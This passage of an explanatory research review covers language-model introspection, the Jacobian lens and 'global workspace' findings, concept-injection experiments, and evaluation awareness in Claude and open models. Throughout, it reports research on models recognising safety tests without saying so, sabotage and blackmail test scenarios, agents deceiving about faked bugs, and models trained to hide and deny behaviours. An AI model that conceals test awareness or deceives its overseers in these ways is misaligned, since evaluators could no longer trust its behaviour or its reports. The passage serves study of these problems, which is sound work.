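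Developers could train models to report their preferences more accurately rather than wait for accurate reports to emerge. Plunkett and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a second round of training on the correct weights for 50 of the characters, then tested the models on the other 50. The correlation between reports and decisions rose from 0.54 to 0.74 in GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 in GPT-4o-mini. They say the highest value in comparable studies of people is about 0.80.

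The second round also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't trained. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what a character such as Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal. The accuracy of their reports rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The models had therefore learned something more general than the answers for particular characters.

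Better accuracy still doesn't guarantee that the reports depend on the preferences. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, examined whether reports depend on much simpler internal states, such as the activation of a single neuron at a given word. They can measure such a value exactly and overwrite it while the model runs, which is much harder with a preference.

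After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' reports closely followed the neurons' natural values. But when Tang and colleagues overwrote those values, many reports didn't follow the change, because the models had learned to infer the values from other information that normally goes along with them. For neurons in late layers, the reports were no better than chance unless the neuron was at the last word before the question. For some layer 2 neurons close to the question, the correlation between the reports and the overwritten values reached 0.86.

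Tang and colleagues then included overwritten values in the training, so that the model had to report the value actually present. They minimised

*L* = *wL*<sub>natural</sub> + (1 − *w*)*L*<sub>overwritten</sub> + *βL*<sub>drift</sub>,

where the first two terms penalise errors on natural and overwritten values, and the third keeps the model's ordinary predictions close to the original. Reports now followed the overwritten values much better and were still accurate for natural ones. They also held up better on text unlike the training data, especially Bengali, as Morris and Plunkett's argument about unfamiliar situations would predict.

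An equivalent test for Prometheus would change his learned weight for noise inside the model and check whether his choice of hotel and his report both change to match. The swap test switches learned weights on and off but never changes one preference to another. Training with such changes might also produce grounded reports about preferences, though possibly only for the preferences it covers. Tang and colleagues' models generalized to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers they hadn't been trained on.

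## Which internal patterns a model can put into words

Tang and colleagues had to train their models to report the values of particular neurons. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a model can name a small set of its internal patterns when asked, without such training, and can also activate them on instruction and reason with them. Most other processing bypasses these patterns, and the model can't report it.

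The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space that all of them can access. If language models have something similar, it could explain why their answers match their actions in some cases and not in others.

### The Jacobian lens

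Gurnee and colleagues looked for reportable patterns with a method they call the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, next or later in the text.

They start by working out what a tiny change to an activation at one layer would do to the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. For tiny changes, the effect is proportional to the change, so a table of slopes describes it. This table is the Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

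*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>, for all *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Averaging the slopes across prompts keeps the model's general tendency to say the word, while slopes from a single prompt would also reflect what the model does with the concept in that prompt. The method reads an activation by multiplying it by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, a single matrix that replaces all the later layers, and then applying the model's normal output step, which gives every token a score.

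Suppose activations had only two numbers. Suppose also that, on average, raising the first by 1 raises the second number in the final layer by 3, and raising the second by 1 raises the first number in the final layer by 1. An activation of (2, 1) then becomes (1, 6). If the output step scores "rugby" by the first number and "spider" by the second, "rugby" scores 1 and "spider" scores 6. (This leaves out a normalisation step.) The logit lens, an older method, applies the output step directly to (2, 1), as if every layer used the same coordinates, so "rugby" would score highest.

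The matrix also gives each word a direction, which researchers can use for steering. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", with the rest unchanged.

They use the term *J-space* for the activity that a few of these directions, usually up to 25, can describe. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. The words are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they are the model's next word, so the proposal concerns the layers in between.

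The lens is approximate. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates it mathematically to the best possible linear readout and describes how nonlinear processing makes the two differ. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to remove this limit, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the readouts and swaps to models that process images.

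### Reports and unspoken steps

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens readout just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". The changed answer is not very surprising, since the method selects directions that make the model say particular words.

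They therefore also derived concept vectors without the lens, using the model's activations when it was asked to talk about each concept. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. When both parts were scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. So most of what a model represents about a concept seems to have little direct influence on its reports. The split itself still makes this result more likely, because the remainder lacks the directions that the lens picked out, which have the strongest average effect on words.

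The experiments on reasoning are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. Swapping the model's internal "spider" direction for its "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction is unlikely to have worked only because it contained some of the answer "8", since swapping the answers directly took effect at later layers.

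One direction can also serve several tasks. After a swap from France to China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Number swaps did badly, either because the model calculates with numbers outside the J-space or because their representations don't match the number tokens.

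The result may not hold equally for other models. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses published by Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps weakly affected what the model reported, and the multilingual tests worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so these tests don't show that Qwen used the intermediate step. Nanda suggests that the facts were too easy, and that the other failures may reflect a weaker model or experimental mistakes. Nanda still accepts that models keep intermediate results in a shared space that the lens partly reveals.

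### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next compared tasks that need the same piece of information, which was a passage's language in one experiment and its line width, in characters, in another.

| Task | Is the information in the J-lens readout? | Does swapping it change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a Spanish passage | Yes | No |
| Name its language, or a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
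| Continue a passage, breaking lines at the right width | No | No |
| State the line width, or the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |

After a swap from Spanish to French, Sonnet 4.5 said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. But the swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could still have taken the language of its continuation from the passage.

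In the line-width experiment, swapping at every position changed one stated width from 46 to 65, but the model still broke its lines in the same place. There was almost nothing to swap during the line-breaking task, because no numbers appeared in the readout. The more important finding is that the model used the width anyway, and that numbers appeared in the readout once a question required them. Similarly, Acharya and colleagues' probes could read word length clearly only when the prompt asked for it.

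This pattern may depend on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the test on models that run their activations through the same layers several times, and found the pattern in only one, Ouro.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment and finding answers in a text hardly changed. It became worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets than the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

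### When an answer should match an action

The proposal predicts that an action and an answer about it share a source when the action depended on the J-space, and can have different sources when the action was automatic. Line-breaking is an example of the second case. The model can state the line width correctly, but changing the number it uses to answer doesn't move the line break, so that number doesn't control the break. This shows a dissociation in only one direction, because nobody changed the width that the model uses for line breaks and then asked for the number.

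Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, suggest in their commentary that Claude 3.5 Haiku's incorrect explanation of how it adds numbers may be a similar case, but they consider the evidence insufficient.

Gurnee and colleagues tested an action that does depend on the J-space, a simple choice between A and B. They told the model that its last choice had made it happy or sad, and asked it to decide whether to repeat that choice. The readout contained words like "repeat" or "switch", and swapping these reversed the model's decision. The swap should also change the model's explanation, but the researchers didn't ask for one.

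The researchers tested the link in the opposite direction by training answers and measuring actions. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on model-written ethical reflections. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise the work of an agent that had faked a software bug. Training lowered its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. In a second test, the model played roles that contained a hidden instruction to deceive. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it to 0.23.

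This is fairly good evidence that what a model is disposed to say can influence what it does. Nanda thinks various theories could have motivated the method and considers it little evidence for the J-lens in particular. However, the removal results link most of the improvement in the first test to directions that the lens identified.

A model may not report a pattern even when it can. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two options and started its reply for it with the one it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model argued for that option, and its reply showed no sign of a conflict.

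The prediction is also hard to apply, because Gurnee and colleagues can't tell in advance whether a task will need the J-space. They suggest treating independence from the J-space as a working definition of "automatic". Until there is another way to identify automatic tasks, the theory can explain a mismatch more easily than it can predict one.

### The comparison with human consciousness

The strongest published criticism is about the name "global workspace". The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* argues that the method assumes its conclusion. The lens selects patterns by how they affect words, so it is unsurprising that they are reportable. The essay adds that no test based on reports could refute a theory that equates consciousness with reportability. It also objects that Gurnee and colleagues exclude the final layers from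 the workspace on grounds they themselves call "somewhat post-hoc". It cites an outside analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5.

The first objection applies well to the sport experiment but less well to the spider experiment. The "spider" direction is constructed to make the model more likely to say "spider", but the method doesn't guarantee that replacing it with the "ant" direction will change the model's answer from 8 to 6. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, similarly point out that it wasn't obvious these directions would have so many different effects.

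They distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The first is that a model has some representations that are available for reasoning and report. The second is that these form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The third is that this stream also connects specialised modules, as global workspace theory requires. They find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. Without a unified stream, a representation could influence an action through one mechanism and an answer through another, so the action and the answer would share information but little processing.

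Dehaene and Naccache are more positive and call the discovery a landmark. They had objected that the model's roughly 25 active concepts far exceeded the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. Later experiments suggested that many of these concepts were related words for the same idea, and that the model held only about six unrelated items at once. Dehaene and Naccache also list large differences from the brain. A transformer passes information forward through its layers without the brain's recurrent loops, and Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past events.

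The commentators also disagree about what a workspace would prove about consciousness. *Access consciousness* means that information is available for reasoning, speech and control of action, while *phenomenal consciousness* means that there is something it is like to be in a state. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter the workspace. Butlin and colleagues think the results make phenomenal consciousness in language models modestly more likely, but they are highly uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

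### Planting a state and asking about it

Researchers can also plant a state in a model and then ask the model about it, as Lindsey did in the injected-thought experiments described earlier. Lindsey tested 50 random words and obtained their concept vectors with the method that Gurnee and colleagues later adopted. *Introspection or entropy?*, a sceptical re-examination using open models, reports that the detection rate of about 20% was for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at the best layer and strength.

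As in Lindsey's "bread" experiment, the visible text is the same whichever concept the researchers add, so the model can get the correct answer only from its activations. A second model couldn't infer the answer from the text, as it could in the sampling-temperature experiment. The design doesn't rule out causal bypassing, since a vector for "lightning" might simply make the word "lightning" more likely.

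Gurnee and colleagues' version makes a crude form of bypassing less plausible. They added the J-lens direction for "lightning" to the user's message, and the model said the word only when naming the injected thought, not earlier in its reply. They also found a possible source of some false reports. When they injected nothing and began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant", which was already prominent in the readout of the prompt. So a false report of an injection can still reflect something inside the model.

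Noticing a change and identifying it are separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect that something had changed even when they couldn't reliably say what. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

Models may also detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates with no false positives, and removing refusal directions improved detection by 53%. A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues' pruned Qwen could usually judge harm but refused to answer. Training can also help, as in *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), where a model with 7 billion parameters learned to name injected concepts that were not in its training data.

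### Whether something changed, and where

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task in which naming the concept doesn't help. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers add a concept vector at one of them, or at none, and the model must give that token's label or answer "none". Adding a vector for "ocean" at the token labelled 6 may make the word "ocean" more likely, but there is no obvious reason it would make "6" more likely. The researchers score only the first token of the reply, so the model can't draw on anything it has already written.

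| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. The scores are averages over six kinds of labels, and they somewhat overstate the models' accuracy because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test. Accuracy also varied a lot. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of untouched runs. With random vectors of the same size, the models found the position less often than chance, so they weren't just responding to a large disturbance.

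Zou and colleagues then patched attention heads at the end of the prompt. In each model, they found 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers (3% to 4% of all heads) that influence whether the model reports a change. One or two *router heads* in a later layer help determine which position it names. When the researchers restored the gate heads' outputs to their values from an untouched run, the model reported far fewer changes, even when the router heads still received information about the position.

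Another test combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the one from the gate heads' run in only 3% to 5%. The two groups of heads aren't fully independent, since both affect how often the model reports a change.

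The gate heads also help explain why models locate some concepts better than others. The main change that reached these heads was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the concepts that models located better, but the heads' queries matched it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. Whether a model reports a state therefore depends partly on how well the state matches these queries. This fits the J-space results, in which a small part of a concept's representation had most of the effect on reports.

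Singh and colleagues object that such results may only show a general ability to detect anomalies. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the change causes the report from inside the model and doesn't translate directly into the answer. Even if they are right, this ability may not help much in explaining an ordinary refusal, which needn't involve anything unusual for the model to detect.

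An explanation also has to connect a state to an action. A model that correctly answers "6" has located a change, but that change didn't affect any other choice. A closer test would plant a state that changes a decision, ask the model for its reason, and check whether the stated reason changes too. As a control, the test would plant an equally noticeable state that doesn't affect the decision. The model should not give that state as its reason.

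## Recognising a test: asking afterwards and watching at the time

A model's decision can also depend on whether it takes a situation to be real. If a model recognises a safety test and behaves better because of it, the result is weak evidence of how it will treat actual users. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. They measure it by asking a model afterwards whether an interaction was a test, by searching what it wrote at the time for mentions of testing, or by reading its activations. These measures can give very different values for the same model.

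### Asking after the interaction

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used tools. (This is not the group that measured generator-validator consistency.) Li and colleagues updated the method and tested 12 newer models, whose AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Each model answers up to five questions about a transcript, such as "Do you think the interaction is from an evaluation of the language model?" The model's score for the transcript is the share of its answers that point to an evaluation.

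The answers depend heavily on the question. GPT-5.4 judged transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work tasks. It chose "evaluation" for 0% to 5% of them when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, and for more than 89% when asked about the interaction's origin. Both answers are defensible, because a realistic task in a benchmark has a practical purpose and an artificial origin. The answers also depend on which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations involving each of the six, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use.

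A "yes" to such a question doesn't show that the model recognised the test while it was acting. Needham and colleagues used fixed transcripts from other models, so the model that answered may not have taken any of the actions in them. Li and colleagues collect new test transcripts from each model, which removes this problem but leaves two others. The question raises the possibility of a test, and the answer can use evidence that arrived after the action. Suppose a model deletes some files early in a task, and a tool later returns an obviously fake result. If asked at the end, the model can correctly say that this was a test, although it had no reason to think so when it deleted the files.

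A question asked afterwards can't change the activations behind the earlier action, but the model may only work out the answer when it reaches the question, so a "yes" doesn't show that it recognised the test while acting. A "no" isn't conclusive either, because the model may answer dishonestly. Assuming honest answers, Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper bound, because a model that can't identify tests when asked is unlikely to notice them unprompted.

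They report the AUC partly because it is less sensitive to the suggestion in the question. If a test scores 0.6 and a real conversation 0.4, and the question raises both by 0.2, the test still ranks higher. The AUC would change only if the question raised some scores more than others. But because the AUC uses only the ranking, it doesn't show how often a model says "evaluation", which matters in the next comparison.

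### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

The UK AI Security Institute has measured both what Anthropic's Claude models answer when asked whether they are being tested and whether they mention it unprompted. In its tests, the model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Anthropic published the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 in the model's system card, the report that accompanies its release.

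| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Refuses safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, recognition of tests more than tripled when the institute asked, while unprompted mentions fell by almost four-fifths. An auditor's conclusion about which model was more aware of tests would therefore depend on which measure they used.

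Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is good at telling tests from real use but "not consistently forthright about this awareness". That would mean the model recognises tests while it acts but has stopped saying so. However, the model may only work out that it was in a test once someone asks. In that case, it has become better at answering the question, and it rarely mentions tests while acting because it rarely considers them at the time.

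The model may also have a lower threshold for calling a conversation an evaluation. Its accuracy with pairs of conversations, which doesn't depend on that threshold, rose only from 72% to 80%. If a model gives each conversation a score, and the scores for tests and for real conversations follow normal distributions of equal width, these accuracies put the two averages 0.82 and 1.19 standard deviations apart. With Opus 4.5's threshold, this improvement would have raised the recognition rate from 12.5% to only about 22%, and the rest of the increase would come from a lower threshold. This estimate is rough, since the two kinds of question may have used different conversations. Confirming it would require knowing how often each model calls a real conversation an evaluation, and the institute's summary doesn't include that rate.

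The fall in mentions could have a separate cause. Opus 4.6 refused far fewer of the research tasks, and its refusals showed less suspicion of the user. A model explaining why it won't help has more opportunity to say the request looks like a test, so the drop in refusals may explain some of the fall in mentions.

The rate of mentions also depends on the tests and on how researchers count. The institute's earlier report, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), gives 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 11.4% in the table. In these tests, another model plays the user and can rewind the conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious. One test can therefore have several branches, and the rate depends on whether researchers count the last branch, any branch or the average. According to Anthropic's card, Apollo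 Research, which also tests models, saw so many mentions in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment.

A model that recognises a test may be reacting to the task rather than to anything fake about the setting. Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulated company, and no model could reliably tell the results from real use. The best model was right on about 62% of pairs. The models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios, and often cited the high stakes. They might be just as suspicious of a real request of that kind. If so, their behaviour in the test could still be representative, even though they recognised it.

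Anthropic also looked for unspoken recognition with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In a contrived blackmail scenario, the oracle's descriptions suggested very high rates of awareness, including in transcripts that never mention a test. This supports Anthropic's interpretation, but the measure can overstate awareness. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the whole transcript if the oracle's description of any token suggested awareness. If the oracle had a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting awareness at each token, and these errors were independent, this method would count 92% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing.

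Mentions stopped falling in later models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic reported more of them for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7 and Mythos. The open-source testing tool Petri gave the opposite result, but Anthropic seemed confident that this result was wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from early June, describes awareness of tests and grading as significant and "not always verbalized". Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported significantly more mentions than in earlier models, and that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use.

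### A probe that steers better than it predicts

If a model internally represents being in a test, the strength of that representation should help predict when the model mentions being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, checked this in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction for each layer from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, this direction separated real conversations from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUC above 0.7 in every model.

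They then generated three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapts strategically to the test). At least 93.9% of every model's replies scored 0. The probe's score for a prompt barely correlated with these ratings. The absolute rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models its peak was lower than the peak for random directions.

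Part of the reason is that mentions are so rare. If a share *p* of replies mention a test, and the probe predicts these mentions with an AUC of *A*, the rank correlation is about

*ρ* = (2*A* − 1) × √(3*p*(1 − *p*)).

With mentions in 5% of replies, even a perfect probe (*A* = 1) would reach only 0.38. For Nemotron, where 0.17% of replies scored above zero, the limit is 0.07. The highest correlation that Heidari and colleagues found, 0.188 in Qwen3-32B, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74, which doesn't sound weak at all. But random directions reached 0.134 in the same model, or an AUC of 0.67, so little of this success was specific to the probe. (The calculation treats every reply as a separate case.)

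The probe may also be a poor measure of recognition. MASK prompts and real conversations differ in topic, style and length as well as in purpose, so a probe could separate them without detecting what the model believes about its situation. The comparison with mentions used only MASK prompts, which would vary much less in whatever sets MASK apart from ordinary conversation. The 16 pairs also state who is talking, so a direction built from them may represent that explicit statement rather than a suspicion the model forms from subtler cues. A weak correlation could therefore mean that recognition and mentions are largely separate, or that the probe doesn't measure recognition well.

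Steering gave a clearer result. Heidari and colleagues pushed four of the models towards the evaluation side of the direction, one layer at a time. The average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effects were irregular and the model sometimes returned nothing.

A direction can predict mentions poorly and still cause them. At full strength, the added vector was as long as an average activation, and ordinary prompts probably differ far less along this direction. The steering doesn't show that the model came to believe it was in a test. A direction that comes partly from the words "AI evaluator" could make the model write about evaluators without that belief, which would be another case of causal bypassing.

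### A model trained to mark tests

To find out whether a probe is poor, researchers need a label for each prompt that records whether the model recognised a test. Asking the model doesn't provide this label, and neither does the source of the prompt, since a real user may be testing the model and the model may mistake a benchmark item for an ordinary request. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create such a label by training Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its response whenever it believes it is being evaluated.

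Donnelly and colleagues first trained the model on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models follow this rule. The model learned the rule, but it now discussed at length in its written reasoning whether it was in a test. They therefore had another model edit these passages out and trained the original model to prefer the edited versions. Afterwards it rarely mentioned tests, except on some exam-style questions, but it still produced the marker.

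The table shows how often the original model mentioned a test and how often the trained model produced the marker. In all three marker columns, the prompt identified the model as an X100. "Test question" means the original model remarked that the prompt looked like an exam or benchmark item, and "intent" means it suspected someone was evaluating it.

| Prompts | Original model: test question | Original model: intent | Marker | Marker if told it is an evaluation | Marker if told it is not |
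|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 44.5% | 1.5% | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.5% | 9.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The marker clearly responds to information about evaluation, since one sentence in the prompt could switch it off almost completely. This is weaker evidence that it measures whether the model recognises a test without being told. A model that has learned the rule "if this is an evaluation, write §" can apply it to an explicit statement without suspecting anything itself.

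A better check is whether the marker appears on the prompts where the original model mentioned a test. The rank correlation was 0.42 for remarks about test questions and −0.09 for suspicions about intent. The marker therefore seems to track whether a prompt looks like an exam question. It doesn't seem to track whether somebody appears to be probing the model's behaviour, which safety testers care about more.

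The training may have contributed to this. Donnelly and colleagues kept only benchmark examples with the marker and real conversations without it, and penalised the model for the reverse. This rewarded the model for distinguishing benchmarks from conversations, so the marker may partly reproduce the dataset labels it was meant to replace. The marker also failed on tasks with tools. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, it appeared in only 6.3% of responses, even when the model was explicitly told in the prompt that this was an evaluation.

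The marker is also still a kind of answer, because the trained model has to determine in every conversation whether to write it, as if someone had added the question to each prompt. An ordinary model may never evaluate whether it is being tested.

### Trying to recover the marker from activations

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether three kinds of method could predict the marker from activations recorded before it appeared. They built all of them on the original model, so none used information about what § means. The methods worked best just before the model began to reason, and the table gives their AUCs at that point.

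| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from contrasting prompts | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Best probe trained on reasoning that mentions tests | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best Jacobian lens readout | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Best activation oracle readout | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely, did best here. Its score combines the probabilities of words about evaluation and words about deployment. But no method was clearly better than chance on all four sets of prompts. The high scores on BBH are misleading because its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the marker with an AUC of 0.97. The last three rows show the best of several versions, which makes the methods look somewhat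 better than they would on new data. The oracle's advantage was especially small, since the best readout from the same model without the oracle training had a median of 0.58.

The probe in the first row comes from prompts by Hua and colleagues, which Heidari and colleagues also used. It was no better than guessing on three of the four sets, yet steering along its direction raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5% to 41%. Heidari and colleagues also found a direction that influences an output but barely predicts it. Rare mentions can't fully explain this pattern, because the outcome here was a marker rather than a mention.

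Despite this failure, the activations may still contain the information. When Donnelly and colleagues generated new responses to the same prompts, the marker usually came out the same way, so the prompt largely determines it. The model has already read the whole prompt just before its reasoning begins. A probe trained on the marker might well succeed, but it could be learning only which prompts lead to §. The experiment shows that methods built without this label can't yet be relied on to find it. It shows how well they detect natural recognition only if the marker is a good measure of that.

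### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise. There is conflicting evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which models that mention a test tend to behave more safely, and experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed mentions of a test in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers.

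The correlation between mentions of testing and safe behaviour is weak evidence of an effect, because a blatantly harmful request is both easier to refuse and easier to recognise as a test. Steering avoids this problem. In Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, suppressing one of four directions related to testing made the model moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions, while suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. In tests for blackmail and research sabotage, bad behaviour stayed near zero even where mentions fell substantially. Anthropic suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would also wonder about tests in real use. But the direction might also affect refusals without involving recognition.

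Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, separated these effects in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They ranked neurons by how much their activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning, and fixed the top 5,000 at the average value they had outside those sentences. Across four models and several benchmarks, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in responses that wouldn't have mentioned a test anyway. Removing the written mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, which fits the small effects Knecht and colleagues found.

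Much of the rest came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. To measure it, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention without changing the activations along the refusal direction. With the made-up refusal direction *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the start of the report, suppose the intervention changes the activations by (−3, −4, −2). The part along *r* is (−3, −4, 0), so they would apply only the remaining (0, 0, −2). Mentions stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals came back, so about half of the original effect came from suppressing refusal itself. Without this second test, an experimenter might have concluded that the model refuses because it recognises a test. The other half of the effect could reflect unspoken recognition or something else that these neurons do.

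Recognition could also hide changes in a model from the people testing it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on harmful advice and measured how their answers to safety questions changed. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests changed as much as the others, so there was no sign that recognition had hidden the change. But a model may respond to a test without recognising it. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models that had learned how evaluations are designed scored as safer, even when they never mentioned a test. If training has only taught a model to be careful with prompts of a certain form, the model may have no belief that it is being tested, and so nothing to report.

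## Questioning models that were trained to hide something

Donnelly and colleagues had to train a marker into their model because they had no other record of whether it recognised a test. Auditors have a firmer standard when researchers train a model to behave in a certain way and to deny doing so, then check how much of that behaviour questioning reveals.

Suppose training makes a model end its replies with film recommendations, but the model denies doing this when asked. Training may have changed what the model writes without giving it any information about the habit to use in its answers. The model may have that information but deny the habit anyway. Or the question may change what the model computes, so that the state that produces the recommendations isn't active when the model answers. Making the model more candid only helps if it has information about the habit when it answers.

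### A model that exploits its graders

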